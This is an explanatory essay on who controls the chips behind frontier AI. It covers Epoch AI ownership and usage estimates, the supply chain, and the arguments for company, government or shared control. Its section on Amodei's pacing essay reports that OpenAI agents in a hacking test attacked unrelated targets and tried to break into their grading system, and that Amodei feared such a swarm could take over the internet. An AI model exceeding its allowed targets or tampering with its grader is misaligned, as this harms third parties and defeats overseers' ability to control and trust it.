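# Who should control the computing power behind advanced AI: company leaders, governments or many hands

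## Who controls the computing power behind frontier AI

Companies build the most capable AI systems by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised computer chips. The chips are expensive and scarce, and a handful of companies own most of them. Whoever directs the chips has a large say in which AI systems exist, who may use them and on what terms. Some people would leave that say with the AI companies and their leaders, some would give it to governments, and some would divide it among many independent holders. Others would let nobody command the largest stocks of chips without agreed limits. All of these positions start from claims about who has the chips now, and the evidence for those claims is patchier than the commonly quoted percentages make it seem.

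### Compute and how to count it

"Compute" is the usual short name for computing power, and by extension for the chips and data centres that supply it. An AI chip performs a vast number of simple multiplications and additions side by side, which is most of the work in a modern AI model. The best known come from Nvidia, an American designer whose H100 cost about $34,000 in 2022. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a single chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven, and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of them. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, and most of the public figures on compute are its estimates.)

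AI developers use chips both to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, over weeks of calculation until the model performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, requires new calculation for every answer, so a popular service needs a large fleet of chips all the time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Much the same hardware can do both jobs, so a company can switch many of the chips that serve its customers to building its next model, though it would lose the revenue those chips were earning.

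Because chips differ in speed, the common unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent rather than the chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates it by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits. The newer TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

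The unit is based on chip specifications, but real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips, and can differ widely from what the specifications suggest. By another measure in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as the hyperscalers, held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone held roughly a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that was in Google's own TPUs.

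Nobody keeps a public register of chips, so these figures are estimated from other data. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data starts with chip sellers' reported revenue and converts it into numbers of chips. Epoch then divides Nvidia's chips among buyers, using Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers, analysts' estimates of who bought what, and a check against each buyer's capital spending. It assigns Google's and Amazon's custom chips to those companies and puts the rest in a large category called "Other".

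The errors can be large. In April 2026 Epoch found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". The correction, listed in Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, some 5% of the world total, which if anything raises the hyperscalers' share. It seems safe to say that five firms hold well over half of the stock, but the eight-point rise in under two years is less certain.

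The newest ownership figures are for the end of 2025, and many more chips have shipped since. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, delivered TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarter's total. Google may not own all of them, because Broadcom had planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a larger plan, in which Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone would enable more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. OpenAI's entire fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Depending on who owns the new chips, the hyperscalers' share could fall even if no new company reaches the frontier.

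Use follows a different pattern from ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI gives these estimates of the compute that five leading American developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
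| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimates in the table vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed its electrical capacity, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips using the power draw of the servers Nvidia was selling at the time (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and Epoch widened the uncertainty interval because a rival's estimate might be biased. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the hard part is guessing how much of the parent company's fleet the AI laboratory gets.

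Epoch AI concluded in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had under 4 million H100-equivalents, out of some 16 million in operation worldwide. Chip sellers had sold about 20 million by then, and Epoch reached the 16 million figure by assuming that a chip takes one quarter to get from delivery to service. If it takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running. The three companies' share of the world's compute therefore lies somewhere between 20% and 30%.

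Epoch also judged that all five developers together probably had less than half. That conclusion depends on the same assumption. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but slightly more than half of 12 million. The rest of the world's AI chips rank advertisements and social media posts, run open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and serve smaller developers, among other uses.

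The leading developers' share is probably rising. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In a deliberately simple projection by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% share and keep growing at that pace. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts about 75% of AI computing power in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. Its chart covers only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the stock Epoch AI estimated to be in operation two months later, so these shares describe a sample. More recent work based on customs and production records, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, puts 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about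 10% in China. Counting by the owner's nationality instead, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. The American share is similar under each method, while China's ranges from about 5% to 15% depending on what is counted, and the EU's 5% is based on the small sample.

### The chain of control

Several parties stand between a chip and an answer on a user's screen, and each can refuse, cut off or redirect the next.

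Control over AI computing power begins with the companies that design and make the chips. Nvidia's designs account for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, but Nvidia doesn't manufacture its own chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them. TSMC needs high-bandwidth memory, mostly from three companies, and lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Developers want more chips than they can get, so a supplier has power over them just by deciding who gets chips first. It has much less control over chips it has already delivered. A developer that lost its supply would keep its existing chips and fall behind gradually. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

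Data centre owners also have some control over this computing power. An owner can decline to renew a lease, give new capacity to another tenant or, physically at least, switch the machines off. Contracts limit when it may lawfully do these things, and the wish to keep its customers also discourages it. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a cloud company), and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The relationship is awkward because Google and Amazon also train models that compete with their tenants' models. A developer's main protection is to rent from several owners. OpenAI added Google and then Amazon, and in 2026 Anthropic added CoreWeave and, more surprisingly, its direct rival xAI. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

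A developer that has secured its capacity decides what to train, how much compute to devote to customers and whom to serve, but its control is incomplete. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also offer OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the developer may have no operational control over the chips that run the models for those customers. Without that control, it cannot reassign the chips to research.

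Executives at the developer or its parent company make the decisions about compute, and they have wide discretion. A board's power to overrule or dismiss them depends on the company's voting structure. Outside estimates had Meta's chips split about evenly between frontier AI and its recommendation systems in mid-2025. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, then made frontier AI the priority and promised the new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", so frontier AI may now have a much larger share of the chips. xAI's executives used the same discretion when they leased an entire data centre to Anthropic, another frontier developer.

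States have power over every party described so far, through their jurisdiction over companies, sites and trade. The United States has made the most visible use of trade controls. It has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, and later loosened them. The think tank IFP, in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), estimated that the case-by-case licences introduced in January 2026 could allow up to one million chips into China. The Netherlands has legal authority over ASML, and Taiwan has it over most of TSMC's plants. But about 72% of recent compute is in the United States, so its courts and agencies have authority over by far the most data centres.

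Countries without such assets have the least control. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a state that relies on American or Chinese models risks degraded service, withheld capabilities or a complete cut-off, while one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. They propose a pooled project among middle-sized countries, assuming that renting foreign compute would leave those countries dependent.

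### Five things that can be concentrated

People who call AI concentrated and people who call it widely spread are often talking about different things. Chip ownership is concentrated among the hyperscalers, and development of the strongest models is concentrated in a partly different group of companies. Many companies can provide AI services even if few develop the models, because anyone with enough hardware can offer an open-weight model to the public. Control over what AI systems are used for looks the most dispersed, since OpenAI serves around a billion people, each of whom chooses what to ask for. The benefits could be spread or hoarded under any of these arrangements, though the falling price of AI helps to spread them.

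People disagree about whether control over the use of AI can stay dispersed when a few organisations hold the chips and models. Sceptics say it cannot, because the companies that hold the hardware and models have the final say and would withdraw access once AI became valuable enough to keep for themselves. Others compare a rented AI system to a rented server or a bank account. The host could in principle seize it, but the host depends on its customers' payments, and contracts and law can make seizure even costlier.

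That comparison is persuasive as long as a company earns more by selling access than by using the chips itself. It is less persuasive if the most profitable use of a chip becomes the owner's own research. Either way, a billion users of one company's service have wide access on terms the company can change, which is not diffusion of control if that means dividing the decisions among independent holders.

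### Why chips are a lever

People can try to influence AI through data, algorithms, talent or chips. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues made the best-known case for chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute is detectable, because frontier training needs large, power-hungry sites; excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical object; and quantifiable, because one can count chips and the operations they perform. They also argued that very few firms control the critical points of its supply chain. Data and algorithms mostly lack these properties, since copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes frontier compute as highly rival, an economic term meaning that what one user takes is unavailable to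 others, and knowledge as nearly the opposite.

The evidence since then supports the argument best where the quantities are large. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, lost access to TSMC under American controls, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Big sites are also hard to hide. Epoch was able to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre.

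Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. The more than fivefold range suggests that small shipments of chips are hard to detect, and the middle estimate suggests that they are also hard to block.

Export controls also leave Chinese customers a lawful way to use restricted chips. According to Epoch AI, they may generally rent chips in data centres outside China, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to supervise cloud companies as well as chip sellers.

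## The case for leaving control with AI companies and their leaders

The company leaders who have written most about control want companies to keep running the chips, training the models and making the daily decisions, while outsiders test the work and can stop its most dangerous parts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made this case in four essays in 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a shorter version in July.

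The case has four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI, whatever any one company decides.
2. A careful developer at the frontier can set standards that others have to match.
3. Companies have expertise and speed that states lack.
4. Rival companies, customers, staff and courts keep each company in check.

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

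### 1. Someone will build it

In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the formula for powerful AI is very simple, and that "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." If every company in the democracies stopped, he expected authoritarian countries to continue, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. On this view, a cautious company that quits gives up its influence and barely delays powerful AI. Amodei called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". He hoped only that chip export controls would hold China back for a few years, so that democracies could use some of their lead to build AI more carefully.

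By September he had changed his mind about slowing down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test of hacking ability, had attacked unrelated targets and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

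- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
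- The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

To limit progress, he favours checkpoints over an open-ended pause. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* (2026), once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further.

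This plan weakens the premise behind it, that one of the leading companies will always build at full speed. Few companies have enough chips to compete at the frontier, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days. If those companies can agree to slow down, the premise is false. Anthropic seems to accept this. Lawfare quotes it as saying that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The premise is still a good reason for a company not to stop alone, but it gives much less support for refusing a joint slowdown.

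Reaching an agreement with China is the harder part of Amodei's plan. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the plan's four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the American-Soviet missile treaties. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions. Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's essay. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times saw an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Without a way to verify a deal, democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

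### 2. A careful developer can pull the others up

Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how his "Race to the Top" strategy is supposed to work. A company publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and detailed risk analyses so that the public learns what to demand. Competition for staff is also meant to spread responsible practices. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic for one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become "much more interested" in it.

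His account of recruitment is an insider's anecdote, and he gives no numbers. The promises to embed evaluators are a better test because they were public. It seems easier to get a rival to match such a promise than to get any company to carry it out in full. OpenAI promised to let evaluators in soon after Anthropic did, and a White House accord later urged the whole industry to take similar steps. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

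Amodei admits that a company influences its rivals more when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz uses this point against him, arguing that a company that can raise standards from second place has less reason to push for first, and that pushing makes its rivals race too. He also thinks that Anthropic's standards, the "top" in question, are far too low. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has measured how much influence a company loses by dropping back, but the burden of proof seems to fall on whoever wants to lead.

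A careful developer must also stay careful when doing so costs it money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a long-time critic of technology executives' manifestos, doubts that conscience and financial interest can align. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes but expects financial interest to prevail. Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to require of others, and that the company will revise any part that gets in its way.

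One reply is that Amodei wanted regulation long before he had the power to shape it, as Alberto points out. In 2023 he asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime. A better reply is that a law would bind Anthropic along with everyone else, whatever his motives, and he has asked for one that would let the government block his own models. Someone who distrusts him can still support it. But this defends the legislation and does little to support leaving decisions to him. Karpf's objection still applies to any voluntary promise that Anthropic could withdraw.

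### 3. Companies know more and move faster

Congress can take several years to pass a law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. He also raises two older worries about regulation, that officials often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs and that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily (the Collingridge dilemma).

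He draws on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety rules. When a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, he says, those that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. The 95% is illustrative, but other fast-moving industries have had the same problem. A company can usually rewrite its own rules much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

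All this is a good reason to involve the companies' engineers in writing and running tests, but it doesn't follow that their employers should have the final say. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground aircraft even though their makers know more about them. Amodei, who uses the same comparison, proposed in June that qualified third parties test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

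In November he set out five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises them in some detail:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, test the models and audit the companies. The government can block internal use as well as release.
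3. Evaluators with employee-like access work inside every frontier company.
4. A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. An agency sets safety and security requirements for each level of capability and blocks models that fall short, even if they pose no imminent danger.

The waiting period shows how much a company will do voluntarily. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That is at most a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

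Hassabis would rely more on the industry. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision. AI companies would provide most of the money, since the body would need first-rate staff and a lot of compute. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks and update its tests perhaps every quarter. Eventually it would write tests the companies had never seen, so that they could not train their models to pass them.

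At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if matters became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios he wanted it working by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same template, according to a Bloomberg report discussed in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

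Under plain self-regulation, a company writes its own rules, judges its own compliance and can drop the rules when they become inconvenient. Amodei would end this immediately by giving a federal agency the power to block models. Hassabis would end it in stages. In the voluntary phase, an outside body would see the models, but a company could still ignore that body. The later phase would need a legal basis. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

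Both plans also need evaluators who can displease a company without risking their future jobs or funding. Karpf says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will apply for jobs at the company they inspect, and that evaluators who earn a similar amount will probably depend on funders with a stake in the company. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He thinks supervisors inside banks do better because the government requires them to be there and can impose heavy fines.

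Amodei's November principles adopt the legal requirement but do not settle how evaluators should be funded. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also reports that METR, the evaluator Amodei names as an example, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Neither tie proves that an evaluation was lenient. A compulsory levy would make evaluators more independent, because a company could not withdraw its money from one it disliked.

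### 4. Rivals, customers, staff and courts keep companies in check

A company that behaves badly can lose customers to a competitor, lose staff, and lose in court. Amodei argues that a company should remain liable for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care, even if it has obeyed every AI regulation.

The legal check on companies is also the best argument in Amodei's essays for preferring them to governments. He ranked AI companies fourth among those who might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. Companies have the chips, models and expertise but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. A government that turned AI on its own citizens might have no higher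 authority to stop it. But Amodei also doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate, and in June he wrote that it would soon be unsafe to entrust AI fully to either companies or governments.

Competition is a less reliable check. Customers notice when a product is bad or overpriced, but they have little reason to punish a company for risks to other people. Meanwhile, companies that delay lose ground to rivals. Amodei calls the result a race to the bottom and proposes restraining competition over speed.

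The American Conservative calls that remedy a cartel. It notes that Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety, and compares his plan to the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, which grew partly out of a General Electric president's scheme for trade associations to keep prices high. It also cites the railway cartels, which lobbied for published rates so that no member could secretly undercut the others. In its view, a slowdown would let AI companies cut their enormous spending without fear of being overtaken, while costly rules kept out newcomers and open-weight models.

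American law reflects a similar worry. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat a pact to slow development as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. If a court found that the pact had no other purpose, it would rule the pact illegal without weighing the benefits, and a safety motive would probably not change that. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against its harms. Companies that invested jointly in safety research and set their own timetables would face much less legal risk.

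The best reply to the cartel charge is that it matters who sets the limit. The members of a cartel decide how much to produce and share the gains. Under Amodei's preferred version, which the magazine itself quotes, regulation would cover all American frontier companies, and an agency would decide when a model could go ahead. The companies could still compete on price, service and safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, likewise argues that antitrust policy can allow joint safety testing and shared information without abandoning its core principles. The reply is much weaker for a private pact under a waiver, because the companies would set the limits themselves.

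The charge about newcomers depends on where the rules begin to apply. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. The California and New York laws that Anthropic supported exempt companies with under $500 million in annual revenue. Hot Air objects that draft legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model by a training run of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in those two states. Hot Air also quotes Amodei as saying that the regulation he has supported applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Even with the lower threshold, a revenue exemption like the two states' would spare nearly all start-ups. It would not help the competitor a cartel would most want to stop, a challenger that had just grown large enough to threaten the leaders.

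### A person, a structure or a market

People who would leave control with companies may be trusting a leader, a company's structure or competition among companies. Evidence that one of these deserves trust is not evidence that the others do.

Trusting Amodei means relying on his judgement and sincerity. His change of mind about slowing down may show that he follows the evidence, but it also shows that one man's opinion can alter a frontier company's policy within eight months. People also can't predict from his good character how his successor would behave.

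A well-designed governance structure could outlast Amodei. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and he wants the industry to try mechanisms that go further. The case for such a structure depends on whether it can overrule a leader when a lot of money is at stake. Even if Anthropic's trust can do that, it has no power over OpenAI, Meta or SpaceXAI. Amodei warns that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices.

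People who rely on competition to check AI companies don't need to trust any leader or board, but they do need several companies of similar strength, each able to take customers and staff from the others. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for a careful developer at the frontier. That argument is most persuasive when one unusually responsible company is ahead, but the further ahead that company gets, the less its rivals can do to check it.

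## The case for government control

Supporters of government control start from the fact that the public gets no vote on what a company does with its compute, even if people trust the company's leader, its structure or its rivals. They also argue that only a state can protect powerful AI from other states, and that companies racing each other need an authority above them to end the race. Their proposals range from testing models before release to confiscating the companies.

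### Legitimacy, security and coordination

*Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, published in The Strategist, argues that a company answers to its owners, while a democratic state answers to all its citizens. It appeared after the American defence department and Anthropic fell out over military uses of Claude. On this view, a government can get by as a customer and occasional regulator while AI is an ordinary product, but not once AI runs much of security and civil life. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote during the dispute that it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Some readers were cynical about his motives because OpenAI had just signed its own defence contract.

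Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more military version of the case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to be the most powerful weapon in existence. He argued that democracies should not try to keep it in check by letting several companies each have their own, just as they do not give several companies nuclear arsenals. He wrote that constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

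This is a good argument for giving the public the final say, but a parliament can have that over an industry without owning any of it. It also matters which part of the government decides. Haydn Belfield (2024) recalls in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the wartime American government hid the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress, the cabinet and the vice-president. A secret AI project run from the president's office could have less democratic consent than a private company working under public law. National governments also don't answer to people in other countries, who would have to live with the results too.

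A more practical argument is that companies cannot protect their work from foreign states. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the frontier laboratories as "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. On a five-level security scale that Belfield takes from the research organisation RAND, no company had reached the third level in September 2024. That level should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, while the top two are meant to stop determined states. *Situational Awareness* helped to popularise the idea of a state AI project, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

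At those levels, staff at an AI company might have to disclose their finances and relationships, ask permission to travel, leave their phones outside and work in small windowless rooms. A company that imposed these rules alone would lose recruits and slow its research. American law would also stop it from rejecting applicants for being foreign, unless the government required it to. Belfield therefore thinks that companies will move to the top levels only if the state compels and helps all of them. That seems right, but the state could do so while the companies stayed private, as it does with arms manufacturers. State control also doesn't guarantee secrecy. Klaus Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project.

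The third argument is coordination. A company that pauses to fix a safety problem may fall behind a rival, but an authority over all the companies could order everyone to wait. Aschenbrenner doubted that ordinary regulation would be fast enough once AI was improving itself and the situation changed every week. He wanted something closer to a wartime chain of command, though he admitted he wasn't confident that a government project would be competent. By September 2026, company leaders themselves were asking for help with the race. OpenAI wrote, in a statement quoted by Mint, that the industry could not responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". However, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for common rules rather than government control, and no American authority could order a Chinese developer to wait.

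### Degrees of public control

"Government control" can mean anything from a test to a takeover. The proposals form a rough scale:

| Step | What the state does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Tests models, or has outsiders test them | The company, which may ignore a bad result |
| Licensing | Requires approval before training or release | The company proposes and a regulator can refuse |
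| Main customer | Buys a large share of the company's services | The company decides what to build; the contract settles what the state may do with it |
| Public stake | Owns shares | The existing owners, unless the shares carry enough votes to block them |
| Public-private project | Trains frontier models jointly with companies | The government on the main questions, after consulting its partners |
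| Full nationalisation | Owns the companies and their compute | Officials who answer to a president or a legislature |

Belfield describes how a government could move from testing to licensing. A company would first notify the government of a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before starting. Regulators would later use independent tests to decide whether it could release the model. The government would enforce these rules by preventing any developer that refused oversight from accumulating enough chips for a frontier run.

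*Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile article by Heffernan, describes two bills in Congress that go further. One would freeze the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release. The other would permanently ban superintelligence, and would halt work on every AI system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules.

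A government that is a company's main customer can influence it by threatening to take its money elsewhere, but it has no formal authority, and a company with a billion other users may be able to refuse its demands. The Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled over whether the company could forbid the use of its models for fully autonomous lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance. The Strategist summarises the Pentagon's position as "You make it, and we'll decide how to use it." A company could accept that position and still make every decision about training and its other customers.

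Proposals for public stakes in AI companies differ mostly in the voting rights they include. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax, paid in shares, equal to half the equity of every company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. A public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion would hold the shares and pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The government would also get voting shares and half the seats on each board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. It could then block decisions but would need support from others to pass its own. OpenAI has suggested a 5% stake, worth about $43 billion, according to Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*, which would share some of the money without changing who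 has control.

Ownership also gives the state a reason to go easy on the companies it regulates. Senator Angus King, quoted by Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable*, asked whether a government would pass a rule that cut the profits of a company it partly owned. The dividend in Sanders's bill would give voters the same conflict of interest, because a strict safety rule that lowered share prices would also shrink their payments. Senator Tim Kaine reported a related complaint from defence contractors, who expect to lose bids to any competitor in which the government has a stake.

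Government stakes in companies are no longer foreign to American practice. The Trump administration has acquired stakes in over 20 companies since 2025, by the Cato Institute's count (2026), and has considered adding AI companies. When Sanders introduced his bill, TAG24 gave it virtually no chance of passing. The Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what the party would do about AI beyond a great deal of oversight.

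### Two plans for a joint project

Aschenbrenner wrote "The Project" mainly as a forecast. He expected alarming demonstrations of AI to persuade Washington to act by 2026 or 2027, much as Covid had within a few weeks in 2020. Some form of government AGI project would then be running by 2027 or 2028. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. He didn't think this had to be literal nationalisation. The companies might work for the defence department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Once the most dangerous period had passed, they would be free to sell civilian products, as Boeing sells airliners.

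Aschenbrenner's political predictions have done worse than his technical ones. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found in May 2026 that the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars he predicted, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Some of his deadlines are still more than a year away. The alarming demonstrations he expected have occurred, including the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but so far they have led to proposals for outside testing and waiting periods rather than a state project.

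Belfield's plan is for a partnership between the American government, allied democracies and the leading AI and chip companies. He compares it with the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which the United States led, allies shared the cost and Lockheed Martin did much of the work. (He also notes that the F-35 became notorious for overruns and delays.) The partnership would use its power as a buyer of chips to draw frontier training into one place:

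1. The partners commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, since other customers have already ordered the current one.
2. They build a cluster in the United States, under American security, and train one frontier model as a pilot.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they repeat the process with each new generation of chips.
4. Chip makers then sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership, for a fixed period.
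5. When the partnership moves on to newer chips, it sells or transfers the old ones to licensed companies and public bodies in the member countries.
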